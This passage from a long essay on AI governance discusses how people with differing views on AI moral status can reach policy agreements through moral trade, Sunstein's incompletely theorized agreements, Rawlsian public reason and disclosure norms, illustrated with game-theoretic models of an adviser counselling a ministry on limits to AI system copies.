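| Both clauses pass, with three-eighths of the research money cut | 5 | 8.75 |

When the groups are evenly matched, passing both clauses is much better for each than fighting. When Martin's group is stronger, the same deal is no better for it than what it could expect to win by fighting, so it will ask for more. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* analyses such bargains with the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When Martin's group is stronger, that deal cuts the research money by three-eighths, if the value of the research is proportional to its funding.

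The terms therefore depend on power as well as on how much each side cares. If Martin's group later lost influence, Ruth's would have a reason to reopen the deal, which is Rawls's worry about a modus vivendi. Some deals are also impossible. Ord notes that people will not make trades that require them to do what their ethics forbids, so if Ruth's group thought it wrong to vote for the ban, no amount of research money would win its support. And a moral trade is sure to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it, and AI systems, if they have interests, take no part in the bargains humans make about them.

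### Applying Sunstein's idea to AI policy

The policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea of incompletely theorized agreement to the divide between people who study AI's present harms and people who worry about more advanced systems. They begin by arguing that if the two camps compete for attention, policymakers may come to treat them as interest groups instead of experts with a common agenda, and others may shape the debate before either camp does.

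Their historical examples include nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 left the field with an oversimplified image, and the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War. Those scientists agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show how much unity contributed, because the Cold War scientists also had good contacts with American policymakers and with their Soviet counterparts.

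Stix and Maas then give two conditions for setting a disagreement aside. The disagreement should look intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. There should also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to solve. When both conditions hold, the parties look for a specific policy that each can support for its own reasons, such as limits on AI tools that manipulate citizens. People concerned with present harms may want these limits as a check on surveillance and unaccountable companies, while people concerned with the distant future may fear that a ruling group could use such tools to impose its values indefinitely. Stix and Maas also suggest military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

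They expect such agreements to reduce public confusion and give policymakers a single coherent proposal. A rule that both camps can support should also last longer, because it would work whether or not AI advances. And cooperation would help people in fields such as health care and content moderation learn from each other's versions of the same problem.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can fail. Because the parties have not examined each other's reasons, they may not know which new development would make them disagree. They may also settle for one policy when a longer conversation would have led both to prefer another. Stix and Maas therefore regard these agreements as stopgaps and think deeper debate is still necessary in the long run.

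Another failure is to agree on words that commit nobody to anything. They give the example "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and contrast it with a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass. Sunstein describes the same pattern in law, where people who all favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Legislators sometimes create an agency by agreeing that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave others to argue over what those words mean. In AI governance, a vague agreement would discourage people from discussing their principles without giving them a usable policy.

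Stix and Maas also acknowledge that others may reject their judgement that AI issues are urgent and the underlying disputes intractable. That judgement is easier to defend for some groups than for others. Sunstein designed his account for judges, who have many cases to decide, must respect precedent and lack a democratic mandate to remake society. He sees no similar taboo on deep moral theories in democratic politics, where such theories inspired the women's movement and the environmental movement. A research institute with five years to study AI's moral status is not under the same time pressure as a judge.

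The divide that Stix and Maas discuss may also be easier to bridge than the one between Ruth and Martin. Stix and Maas think its most important source is practical, such as doubt about whether today's policies could influence AI systems built much later. Experience could reduce that doubt, but it is less likely to settle whether only humans matter morally.

### Reversible and permanent decisions

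Suppose a law required AI developers to report dangerous failures to a public agency. Ruth might support it because the reports could reveal signs of suffering in AI systems, Martin because they could show humans losing control of those systems, and a member of the AI ethics community because they could expose biased decisions about jobs or credit. All three can agree on who must report, how soon and to which agency. If the law works badly, the legislature can amend it.

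Even here, their unstated reasons will matter once they have to define "incident". Ruth will want developers to report an AI system's apparent distress, and Martin will say that this is not an incident. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) suggests that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. Ruth and Martin could list the events they both want reported, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, and leave apparent distress for a later amendment. Ruth would lose that argument for now, but she could raise it again next year.

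Agreements on policy that leave ethical disagreements unsettled are tolerable largely because the losers, in Sunstein's phrase, "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win on another occasion. He also values the room these agreements leave for moral views to change. A decision that permanently fixes who or what holds power would remove both advantages. If a constitution gave AI systems lasting authority over society, Martin could not expect to win next time. If it permanently excluded AI systems from power, the systems and anyone who later came to think they deserved a share could not expect to win either.

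Whether to debate a policy's moral foundations before adopting it can depend on how long the policy will last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistaken policy does 1 unit of harm a year. Debating first would cut the chance of a mistake from 30% to 20%, but the delay would do 5 units of harm. The debate would prevent 0.3 units of expected harm if legislators review the policy every three years and correct any mistake, and 100 units if the policy will last for 1,000 years, so it is worth the delay only in the second case.

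Sunstein's own account allows for this. He thinks it appropriate to challenge people's deepest commitments when a problem cannot be resolved without doing so, or when those commitments deny the basic dignity of all human beings. The question of who should hold power permanently seems to be such a problem. But decisions of this kind are hard to recognise in time. A legislature can repeal any single law that delegates a task to AI, but after fifty such laws there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work. People who want to leave their ethics out of each decision would still need to discuss where the decisions are leading as a whole.

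### Fair compromise or moral truth

People may still disagree about ethical foundations after discussing them, and sometimes a group must decide anyway. It then has to choose between seeking a fair compromise and seeking moral truth, two aims that Robinson distinguishes. She originally called the first a political solution and the second an epistemic one.

The choice between a political and an epistemic solution can change the result even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a committee of ten must decide whether to delete an old AI system that has goals but shows no sign of feeling anything. Eight members think deletion is harmless and two think it is a grave wrong. A majority vote, which is a political solution, favours deletion. An epistemic solution might treat the split as evidence, give the minority's view a 20% chance of being correct and compare the stakes. If wrongly deleting the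 system would be 100 times as bad as storing it needlessly, this solution favours keeping it.

Each method has a weakness. The vote ignores how bad a mistake would be, while the calculation gives great influence to anyone who claims the stakes are enormous. If the two members said deletion would be a million times as bad as needless storage, they would win even if the committee gave their view only a 0.001% chance of being right.

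Robinson compares the two approaches and finds neither better in general. A vote may seem more acceptable to the people affected, but an epistemic procedure could also give each of them an equal say. Epistemic solutions aim directly at the truth, but a vote may come close to it if large groups judge moral questions well. She proposes choosing whichever approach carries less moral risk, meaning the chance of acting wrongly and how much one would lose by doing so.

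A person can be unsure about a policy but confident about how to settle the disagreement over it. Robinson gives the example of a seat belt law, which some people think morally necessary because it saves lives and others find repugnant because it restricts freedom. Someone might not know which side is right but be sure that a compromise, such as a small fine, is the right response. Others may dispute that too, and the debate over how to settle the disagreement could continue indefinitely, so at some point the group has to adopt a method that not everyone accepts. Under her test, permanent decisions deserve special care because they put the most at risk whichever method the group uses.

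### Keeping good futures within reach

If the stakes are that high, it may be better not to choose a final destination yet. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes this in *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this approach to a teenager getting a good education before she knows what to do with her life.

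MacAskill rejects utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal society, because past utopias often look horrible to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since superintelligence would bring many at once and people would need a way to decide which to solve first. He would instead pursue things that are useful to a society whatever future its members want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose well, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible and encouraging people to reflect on their values.

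The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia in a footnote as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. This definition is less cautious than the list of useful things, which includes a very low risk of catastrophe.

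MacAskill wants the concept of viatopia to be useful to people who do not judge actions only by their consequences. He counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone could hold that a future is not near-best if a dictator seized power to bring it about. For people who reject numerical comparisons of value, he suggests defining viatopia as a state with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

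But the concept of viatopia still depends on what makes a future good. In the earlier comparison of futures A and B, permanent human control is the best available result on the human-centred view, but on the total view it yields less than a tenth of the possible welfare if AI systems count. Ruth and Martin could both endorse viatopia but disagree about whether a particular society was one, which would be the kind of vague agreement Stix and Maas warn against.

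Keeping options open is also a contested moral choice. If Martin thinks handover would be a terrible wrong, he has no reason to keep it available, just as nobody thinks a country should preserve the option of bringing back slavery. Someone with the person-affecting view may object that people will die while society reflects. Options can also conflict. A society that has created a trillion digital minds can no longer choose a future without them unless it is willing to get rid of them.

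MacAskill could reply that his proposal requires less faith in one moral view than any utopia does, and that Martin might be wrong about handover. This is a good reply to someone who is unsure, but it will not persuade someone who is certain. The objection is also much weaker against the parts of the proposal concerning scientific knowledge and peace, which almost everyone has a reason to want, than against the option of handover, which matters only to people who think it might be acceptable.

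Forethought's readers raised further doubts. One argued that there is no "we" that could hold such a discussion, since even enlightened people agree on so little. Another asked how AI companies and the people affected by their products would reach agreement before irreversible changes began. A third, who liked the idea, wondered whether society should keep its options open forever, in case a future that seemed excellent turned out to be a dead end.

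The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a different reason for not choosing one ideal society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. He proposes a "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people are free to leave, and no one may impose their vision on others. MacAskill mentions this as one possible form of viatopia. For example, some communities might live alongside digital minds, and others might exclude them.

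Nozick's proposal works better for disagreements about how to live than for disagreements about who counts morally. If one community ran digital minds that suffered and could not leave, Ruth would not accept that it was merely pursuing its own ideal. Martin would see no victims and therefore no reason to interfere. A right to leave also would not help if one community built an AI system that could overpower all the other communities.

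### What members have to reveal

Each of these routes depends on different information. An overlapping consensus requires members to show that they support the terms on principle. If Martin suspects that Ruth will back a rule only until she has the votes to repeal it, he will treat it as a modus vivendi and prepare for its collapse. It would help if Ruth explained how the rule follows from her ethics, even if he never adopts them.

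While a vote requires only members' positions on the proposal, an epistemic solution requires the group to know what they believe about the moral question, how confident they are and preferably how they reached their views. The last of these matters because ten people who adopted an opinion from the same teacher provide less evidence for it than ten who came to it independently.

Moral trade requires each side to state its priorities. Ruth's group must let Martin's know that it cares four times as much about the research as about the ban, although it need not say why. But it has a motive to lie. If Ruth's group secretly favoured the ban, it could pretend to oppose it and collect the research money for votes it would have cast anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, since each side must believe that the other would not have done its part otherwise. Receipts can prove that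 people kept their promises, but not what they would have done without the deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest among friends and people of known character, which gives an advantage to communities whose members already know one another's views.

An incompletely theorized agreement may need silence about foundations. Sunstein considers it respectful not to attack people's deepest commitments when a decision does not require it. Martin might vote for incident reporting but refuse if the preamble declared that the suffering of AI systems matters. To make the agreement more durable, he and Ruth could each say what evidence would lead them to withdraw, without explaining why. Even that would be hard to do without revealing their ethical views. If Martin said that no evidence of suffering in an AI system would make any difference to him, Ruth would learn most of what she could have learned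 by asking about his ethics.

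## Philosophical argument: the case for and against a norm of stating ethical views

Ruth could ask Martin whether he thinks only humans matter, and he could decline to answer. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what his silence would lead her to believe and what she is relying on him for.

### Lying, withholding and not volunteering

Someone lies when she asserts something she believes is false so that others will believe it. She withholds a view when she keeps it from people who have asked for it or who she knows are relying on her to mention it. If nobody has asked for it or is relying on her to mention it, she is merely not volunteering it.

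Suppose a legislator asks Martin why he opposes legal protections for AI systems. If he answers that the systems feel nothing, and that he would change his mind if they did, he is lying. If he says he would rather not discuss his moral views, he is withholding them openly, and the legislator can ask someone else. If he talks only about the cost of the bill and lets her assume that cost is what matters to him, his silence about his moral views misleads her. If she had asked only whether the courts could enforce clause 4, he could have answered without mentioning ethics.

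The campaigners Leahy and Gabe argue in *Lying is cowardice not strategy* that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leaves people with false ones. They complain that many people in AI safety privately think a saner world would halt progress towards human-level AI, yet publicly promote milder measures to keep their influence. They want a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters. One reader, who worked at an organisation they criticised, replied that most people would not call this reticence lying, and that accusing people of bad faith makes it almost impossible to keep reasoning with them. Another agreed with most of the essay but said that, in his experience, people in AI governance say things they think are true and leave out others that would damage their credibility.

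Leahy and Gabe are right that silence can deceive, as Martin's does when he talks about costs. But openly refusing to answer does not give anyone a false belief, and a community could ban both lying and misleading silence under any of the four disclosure norms. The value of honesty is therefore not enough to justify requiring people to state their ethical views.

### Arguments for stating ethical views

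People are entitled to judge those who have power over them. Those who shape AI policy have some power over a future that everyone will share, and the rules often let them choose how to use it. The public cannot judge what they are likely to choose without knowing what they think a good future is, so they should make those views public.

One reply is that the public usually judges powerful people by what they do. Voters can read a minister's bill or a foundation's list of grants without knowing anyone's private views, and most members of an AI governance community have too little power to owe the public a statement of theirs. This seems right about junior staff. But a record comes too late when a decision is permanent, and outsiders often cannot tell who influenced it. Staff from AI laboratories and from think tanks that shape US policy attended the "Worthy Successor" symposium, but according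 to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of Vox's article, the reporter could quote only the keynote speakers by name. Attending does not prove agreement, and readers could not find out who agreed.

A second argument for stating moral premises is that colleagues can correct a bad premise only if they know that someone's advice rests on it. Such a premise can lead to bad advice even when the adviser has the facts right. For example, an analyst's spreadsheet might compare two rules on deleting AI systems and give AI welfare no weight. Colleagues who see only the totals may check the arithmetic and miss the assumption.

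But she could solve this problem without revealing her own ethics by printing the totals twice, once with AI welfare counting for nothing and once with it counting as much as human welfare, and letting readers choose. This kind of conditional disclosure has much of the benefit of stating her views, with few of the drawbacks. However, people can vary only the assumptions they have noticed. Someone who has never doubted that only humans count may not realise that this is an assumption until a colleague disagrees.

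Advisers may also mislead people when they offer one reason for a policy and act on another. Listeners judge a proposal partly by the reason they hear for it. If the real reason is different, they will misunderstand the proposal's purpose and will not foresee when its supporters might abandon it. Advisers should therefore state their real reason.

Nate Soares argues along these lines in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction. After the bill failed, he concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation that would protect established companies. He thought that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that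 listeners can often tell when something is "fishy". A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly less controversial version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both interpretations.

The best reply is that people often have several good reasons for a policy, and they deceive nobody by giving the one their audience is most likely to share. This is a fair defence if the reason they give would be enough on its own. Suppose Ruth recommends incident reporting to a ministry and cites only the risk that humans might lose control of AI. That is fair if she would still recommend it knowing that AI systems could not suffer, but otherwise she is misleading the ministry.

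Speaking plainly may also do less harm than advisers fear. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, whose author designed a lobbying programme for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that the group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers about extinction risk and the regulation of superintelligence, and that 112 supported its campaign. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. He looked up five and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The campaign is good evidence that lawmakers will listen to an alarming message, but much weaker evidence that they will act on it.

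Neither Soares's experience nor ControlAI's is much evidence of how people would receive unusual ethical views. ControlAI found persuasion easy because lawmakers already want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. People can worry that AI might kill everyone without revising their values, but they would probably have to revise them to accept that AI welfare could outweigh human welfare. A frank speaker can also choose what to emphasise. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* questions communication that centres on catastrophe, at a time when most Americans want AI safety rules but legislation is slow or moving backwards. Its advice about opening sentences is compatible with telling people about extinction later in the conversation.

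The remaining argument for disclosure is that colleagues waste effort when they argue over evidence but really disagree about values, or the other way round. Stating their ethical views would show them which kind of disagreement they have. Bristow and colleagues recommend the related practice of being "surprising validators", people who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. They hope this will help people who keep quiet because each believes that nobody else in the community shares their doubts.

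But a general statement of ethics may not show where a disagreement lies, since two people who both hold the total view can take opposite sides on a bill. Surprising validators are also persuasive only because listeners already know, or think they know, which side the validators are on.

### Arguments against stating ethical views

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people deciding what to say in public consider how much their words will affect the outcome, how speaking will affect their reputation and how much they value expressing themselves honestly. One person's words rarely change the outcome, so concern for reputation often determines what people say. Each person who conforms makes the dominant view look more popular than it is, which increases the pressure on others to conform.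 Kuran used this theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

His theory suggests an argument against compulsory disclosure. If everyone has to state an ethical view, colleagues can reward approved views and punish others, and people with unpopular views can protect themselves by misstating them. The community then mistakes false answers for sincere ones, so it would be better off not asking. For example, a junior analyst might think AI welfare matters while her director finds the idea dangerous. She can keep her view to herself where silence is the default, but if everyone must speak, even refusing might give her away, so she has to choose between exposing herself and lying.

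Defenders of disclosure can answer that silence also distorts what people believe about one another. If nobody states an unusual view, everyone who holds it may feel alone. Kuran's theory implies that a few people who state such a view without being punished can make it easier for others to do so. The harm comes from the penalty for stating an unwelcome view, so a community that removed that penalty could gain from being more open. Removing it is difficult, however, because a director can promise not to dismiss anyone but cannot make colleagues include them socially.

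Another objection is based on freedom of conscience. People should be able to work out their deepest convictions without an employer or the public watching. Compulsory disclosure would take this freedom away, so no community should impose it. The intrusion would be especially serious for people whose ethics are part of their religion.

Those who advise governments, though, have chosen a role with duties that private citizens lack. Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and many officials have to declare their shareholdings, whether or not doing so improves their advice. A duty to disclose only the ethical views that affect the advice would let people keep most of their ethical views private. The comparison with shares is imperfect, because an official can sell her shares but can't give up her convictions in the same way, and if she lost her job for stating one, the duty would in effect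 be a test of belief.

A norm of stating ethical views would push people who are still undecided to commit too early. They may be unsure what makes a being matter morally, and may find it embarrassing to change a position they have taken publicly. But they could state their uncertainty instead. An adviser could write that she currently sees a one-in-five chance that an AI system with goals but no feelings matters morally, and that she expects to revise the figure. This is likely to work better in a note to a ministry than in a newspaper interview, where a headline writer may omit the probability.

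Listeners who know a speaker's moral allegiances may also dismiss her arguments because of them. Since an argument's soundness does not depend on the speaker's other beliefs, disclosure would then make listeners worse at judging arguments. In an example from Bristow and colleagues, some critics in AI ethics trace the safety community's concerns to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great importance to the distant future. Some of these critics think the influence of such ideas undermines the whole safety agenda. Others reply that preventing AI catastrophes is worthwhile whatever else the people who worry about them believe.

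That reply is correct for arguments that listeners can check themselves. But a minister who asks an expert how much a rule would slow research relies on the expert's judgement about which evidence to include. Knowing the expert's aims helps the minister decide how much to trust the answer. Disclosure is therefore more useful for this kind of testimony than for arguments laid out in full.

Finally, stating an ethical view is much riskier for some people than for others. A tenured professor who says that only beings with souls matter may lose a few invitations, while an analyst on a one-year contract who says so may lose her career. Members of a small religious or moral minority may face the same risk at any rank. A norm that treats them all alike is unfair, and some of them may leave. Even writing about the field's divisions can seem risky. Bristow and colleagues left out some references and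 the names of people who had commented on their paper because the topic was so sensitive.

Silence also burdens people with minority views. When nobody states the ethical views behind an institute's work, the majority's assumptions can pass for common sense, and anyone who rejects them has to argue on terms they never accepted. An institute could reduce both problems by expecting directors and funders, who usually risk least, to state their views first, while leaving junior staff free to say nothing.

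### Public reason and the proviso

Even if people are free to state their ethical views, they may owe others a different kind of reason when they help make laws. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from the fact that free societies produce many reasonable but incompatible "comprehensive doctrines", Rawls's term for broad religious, philosophical and moral outlooks. Since citizens cannot expect to agree on these, he asks them to settle fundamental political questions by public reason. He thinks they should justify their positions by political values, such as equal liberty or the common defence, in terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this a duty of civility, and says it is a moral duty because a legal one would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

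The duty applies only to constitutional essentials, such as who may vote, and to matters of basic justice. It falls mainly on judges, officials and candidates for office. Other citizens fulfil it by holding officials to it. It does not apply to what Rawls calls the background culture, which includes universities, churches and other associations. Staff at a think tank or in a laboratory's ethics seminar may therefore argue from any doctrine.

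Rawls also allows people to introduce comprehensive doctrines into official politics at any time, as long as they "in due course" give political reasons strong enough to support the same conclusion. He calls this condition the proviso. A legislator may tell the story of the Good Samaritan to argue for a welfare programme, but she must go on to defend the programme in terms of political values. Rawls sets no exact deadline and leaves the details to good sense.

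Rawls also describes two ways of speaking that might help a divided community. In "declaration", people explain how their own doctrines support shared political principles. In a dispute over public money for church schools, for example, each side may come to doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution, and Rawls thinks it wise for both to explain themselves. In "conjecture", someone argues from premises she thinks others hold and openly says that she does not assert them herself. Ruth could do this without misleading Martin by telling him that she cares about suffering in AI systems, but that even if only humans count, incident reporting would protect them.

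Public reason is therefore compatible with considerable openness about ethics. It limits which reasons can justify a law, and leaves people to decide how much else to reveal. But it requires sincerity, since Rawls thinks officials must believe that the public reasons they would offer are sufficient. If an official's real reason is unpopular and she instead gives a public reason she considers insufficient, she fails this test even if everything she says is true.

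A common objection is that public reason burdens some doctrines more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, some critics regard it as secularism in disguise, because there are secular considerations that everyone can accept but no religious ones. Defenders reply that it also excludes utilitarianism, and Rawls puts secular moral doctrines on the same level as religious ones. In a debate about AI, neither a theologian nor someone who holds the impartial total view could justify a basic law from their doctrine alone under public reason.

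This reply shows that the rule is the same for everyone, but some people may still find it harder to follow than others. Someone with a human-centred view can usually restate her case in terms of citizens' safety or the general welfare. This is harder for someone who cares about AI systems for their own sake, because she must offer reasons that free and equal citizens could accept, and AI systems are not citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar problem with animals. Critics think we cannot use public reason to decide how to treat animals without relying on disputed claims about moral status.

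*Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses AI personhood in terms of Rawls's political conception of the person. It emphasises that a political conception of justice must be "freestanding", meaning its justification may not depend on any particular comprehensive doctrine. If no freestanding conception can settle whether AI systems count as persons, people may have to rely on their own comprehensive doctrines. Some defenders of public reason would rather postpone the decision, look for a compromise or even choose at random.

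The philosopher Jürgen Habermas allows citizens to argue in whatever religious or moral language they prefer, but asks that their reasons be translated into generally accessible terms before those reasons enter parliaments, courts and ministries. Finlayson (2021), in *No proviso*, argues that many readers mistake this for Rawls's proviso and so wrongly assume that objections to one also apply to the other.

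### A grant-maker advises a ministry

Clara runs the AI programme at a large foundation. She thinks AI systems may well have welfare, and that if there were enough of them, their combined welfare could outweigh that of all humans. A ministry asks for her advice on a draft law that would require developers to get a licence before training very powerful systems. The law would also limit how many copies of a system a developer may run, and require developers to delete any system that fails a safety test.

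Clara supports the licence because an AI catastrophe would be bad for everyone. She recommends storing failed systems instead of deleting them, so that investigators can study what went wrong. She also advises the ministry to drop the limit on copies, saying it would be hard to enforce. If she thought only humans counted, she would give the same advice on the licence and storage, but she would keep the limit because it would contain the damage if a system turned out to be dangerous. Her real objection is that the limit might prevent an enormous number of good lives.

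| Norm | What Clara would have to state | To whom | With what protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence by default | Nothing about her ethics, though she may not lie if an official asks | Nobody | Her views stay private unless someone leaks them |
| Free choice | Nothing, though she may say as much as she likes | Anyone she chooses | The foundation guarantees that neither speaking nor declining will cost her job or her budget |
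| Disclosure by advisers and agenda-setters when it would change their advice | That she gives weight to AI welfare, and would otherwise keep the limit on copies | The officials who asked for her advice, and the public if the ministry publishes it | The ministry asks every adviser the same question and excludes nobody because of the answer |
| Disclosure by everyone | Her underlying ethical views in general | Colleagues, officials and the public | The foundation can protect her job, but not her reputation |

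Silence by default protects Clara's conscience but leaves the ministry with a misleading reason for dropping the limit. She could avoid misleading anyone by saying she has a moral objection she would rather not explain, but this would give officials little they could use. If her view became public after the law passed, opponents could also portray the whole law as her hidden agenda, including the licence, which she would have supported under almost any ethical view.

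Letting people choose whether to state their ethical views suits most of Clara's colleagues, who neither advise governments nor decide what to fund. It works less well for Clara because she has a motive to keep quiet about the limit on copies, the issue on which the ministry most needs to know her view.

If Clara has a duty to disclose ethical views that would change her advice, the ministry gets this information without her having to explain the rest of her ethics. Disclosure also helps the minister, who will have to defend the law in public. The minister now knows that Clara does not find the enforcement problem decisive, and can look for a better public reason to drop the limit or decide to keep it. Clara could add a declaration in Rawls's sense, explaining why she would accept a democratic decision to keep the limit even though she thinks it a mistake. For advisers and people who set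 agendas, this duty to disclose seems the best of the four norms.

If everyone disclosed their ethical views, the assistant who checked Clara's figures would too. The ministry would learn almost nothing from the assistant's views, and the assistant might have far more to lose than Clara. If the foundation wants to know what its staff believe, it can run an anonymous survey.

The duty on advisers relies on Clara to judge whether her ethics would change her advice, and she may talk herself into believing that the enforcement problem alone justifies her advice. To make this harder, the ministry could ask all advisers whether their recommendations would change if AI welfare counted for nothing, and whether they would change if it counted as much as human welfare. Martin would have to answer too, because questioning only Clara would treat the human-centred view as if it were not an ethical view.

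Another problem is that other people may not be as frank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether duties of sincerity still hold when many participants in a debate behave strategically. A company that opposes the limit on copies to protect its profits might claim to be defending innovation, while Clara lost the argument because she was candid. An AI governance community cannot impose its norm on companies, but a ministry can ask everyone it consults the same questions, including questions about money.

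Because Clara is a funder, stating her ethical views could also cause preference falsification, as researchers who want her money may claim to share them. She could reduce this risk by publishing her grant criteria and never asking applicants about their ethics. Keeping quiet would not remove the temptation to pretend, since applicants can often guess a funder's views from the projects she has already supported.

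## Formal models: what groups gain and lose from differing values and from disclosure

The case for making Clara tell the ministry that she gives weight to AI welfare is partly that officials get better advice when they know what their advisers want. Economists have checked this idea in simple mathematical models of advice, and it is sometimes false. Other models concern whether groups solve problems better when their members differ, and why people who privately agree may all stay silent.

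### Advice from someone with different goals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a fact and a listener who does not. The adviser sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself does not change either one's payoff, and the listener cannot check whether it is true. In the standard example, the fact *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants her action *y* to equal *θ*, and her loss is (*y* − *θ*)². The adviser wants *y* to equal *θ* + *b*, so *b*, which both of them know, measures how far apart their goals are.

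Suppose the ministry wants to allow as many copies of an AI system as is safe. Clara knows the safe level, *θ*, on a scale from 0 (one copy) to 1 (the most any developer has requested). Because she values the lives of the extra systems, she would accept a little more danger and set the limit slightly higher, at *θ* + *b*.

If officials believed any number she gave them, she would add *b* to the true one. If they expected this and subtracted *b*, she would add more. No exact figure from her is therefore credible, though a rough category can be. If she can say only "low", "medium" or "high", moving up a category would raise the limit by much more than she wants, so she has no reason to lie except near the boundaries. At each boundary she must be indifferent between the two limits the ministry might set, which makes every category 4*b* wider than the one below it. So *N* categories fit between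 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so Clara can send at most three distinguishable messages. "Low" covers 0 to 0.13, "medium" 0.13 to 0.47 and "high" 0.47 to 1. The ministry picks the middle of the category she names, and its expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it chose 0.5 without her advice. The table shows the most informative advice possible for several values of *b*.

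| Difference in goals, *b* | Distinguishable messages | Ministry's expected loss | Ministry's loss if Clara sets the limit herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |

When *b* is 0.25, a single category covers the whole range and the ministry learns nothing from the message. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' goals get closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such categories exist, and the theorem still holds.

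Clara does not benefit from being vague. Her own expected loss is the ministry's plus *b*², so both would be better off if she could commit to telling the whole truth. As the last column shows, the ministry would also do better to let her set the limit when *b* is below about 0.29. Delegation is less attractive in practice, because officials seldom know *b* precisely and may find it hard to take the power back.

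Ethical differences within a group matter to the extent that they divide members on the decision at hand. For Ruth and Martin, *b* is zero as long as both believe that AI systems feel nothing, so they could share every relevant fact. If one of them began to suspect otherwise, each would have reason to doubt the other's account of the evidence. Two people with identical ethics may also have a large *b* if one of them would lose a grant depending on the answer.

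This gives a team that relies on its members' word some reason to share premises, but it doesn't mean a ministry should take all its advice from one such team. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) extends the analysis to two advisers who speak in turn. It finds that a second adviser never helps if they lean the same way as the first, but always helps if they lean the opposite way. The ministry could therefore learn more from Clara and Martin than from Clara and a colleague who shares her views.

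The assumption that fits AI governance worst is that people can lie without penalty and nobody can check what they say. Engineers can test Clara's claim that a limit would be hard to enforce, and she has a reason to be honest because she will want the ministry to consult her again. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and examines the case in between, where people can lie but face a penalty for it. Small professional communities probably fit this middle case, so the table likely overstates how much their members hide from one another.

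The model also measures results against fixed goals. If Clara is right that AI welfare matters, the ministry's target is mistaken, and she would help the ministry by changing what it wants. But Crawford and Sobel's adviser can only change what the listener believes about *θ*.

### When compulsory disclosure makes advice worse

In many real cases, the listener does not know the adviser's leaning. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare a rule that forces the adviser to reveal her leaning with a situation in which she can only make unverifiable claims about it. In many of the cases they study, both adviser and listener do better without the rule.

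For example, using invented numbers, suppose an adviser is equally likely to want the limit on copies 0.25 too high or 0.25 too low. If she must reveal which, the ministry knows that *b* is 0.25 in that direction, and she cannot tell it anything useful. The ministry's expected loss is then 0.083.

Now suppose her leaning stays hidden and she can say only "high" or "low". She says "high" whenever she would like a limit above 0.5, which means *θ* is above 0.25 if she leans upward and above 0.75 if she leans downward. The ministry does not know which way she leans, but in either case "high" is a sign that *θ* is larger. It does best by setting the limit at 0.69 when it hears "high" and 0.31 when it hears "low". The ministry's expected loss falls to 0.048, and the adviser's falls from 0.146 to 0.064.

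The same two words would not work if she disclosed her leaning. Knowing that she leaned upward, the ministry would take "low" as a sign that *θ* was very low and set a very strict limit. She would then say "low" in fewer and fewer cases, until she always said "high" and the ministry learned nothing from it. When officials do not know which way to correct for her leaning, they respond more moderately, and she has a reason to keep using both words.

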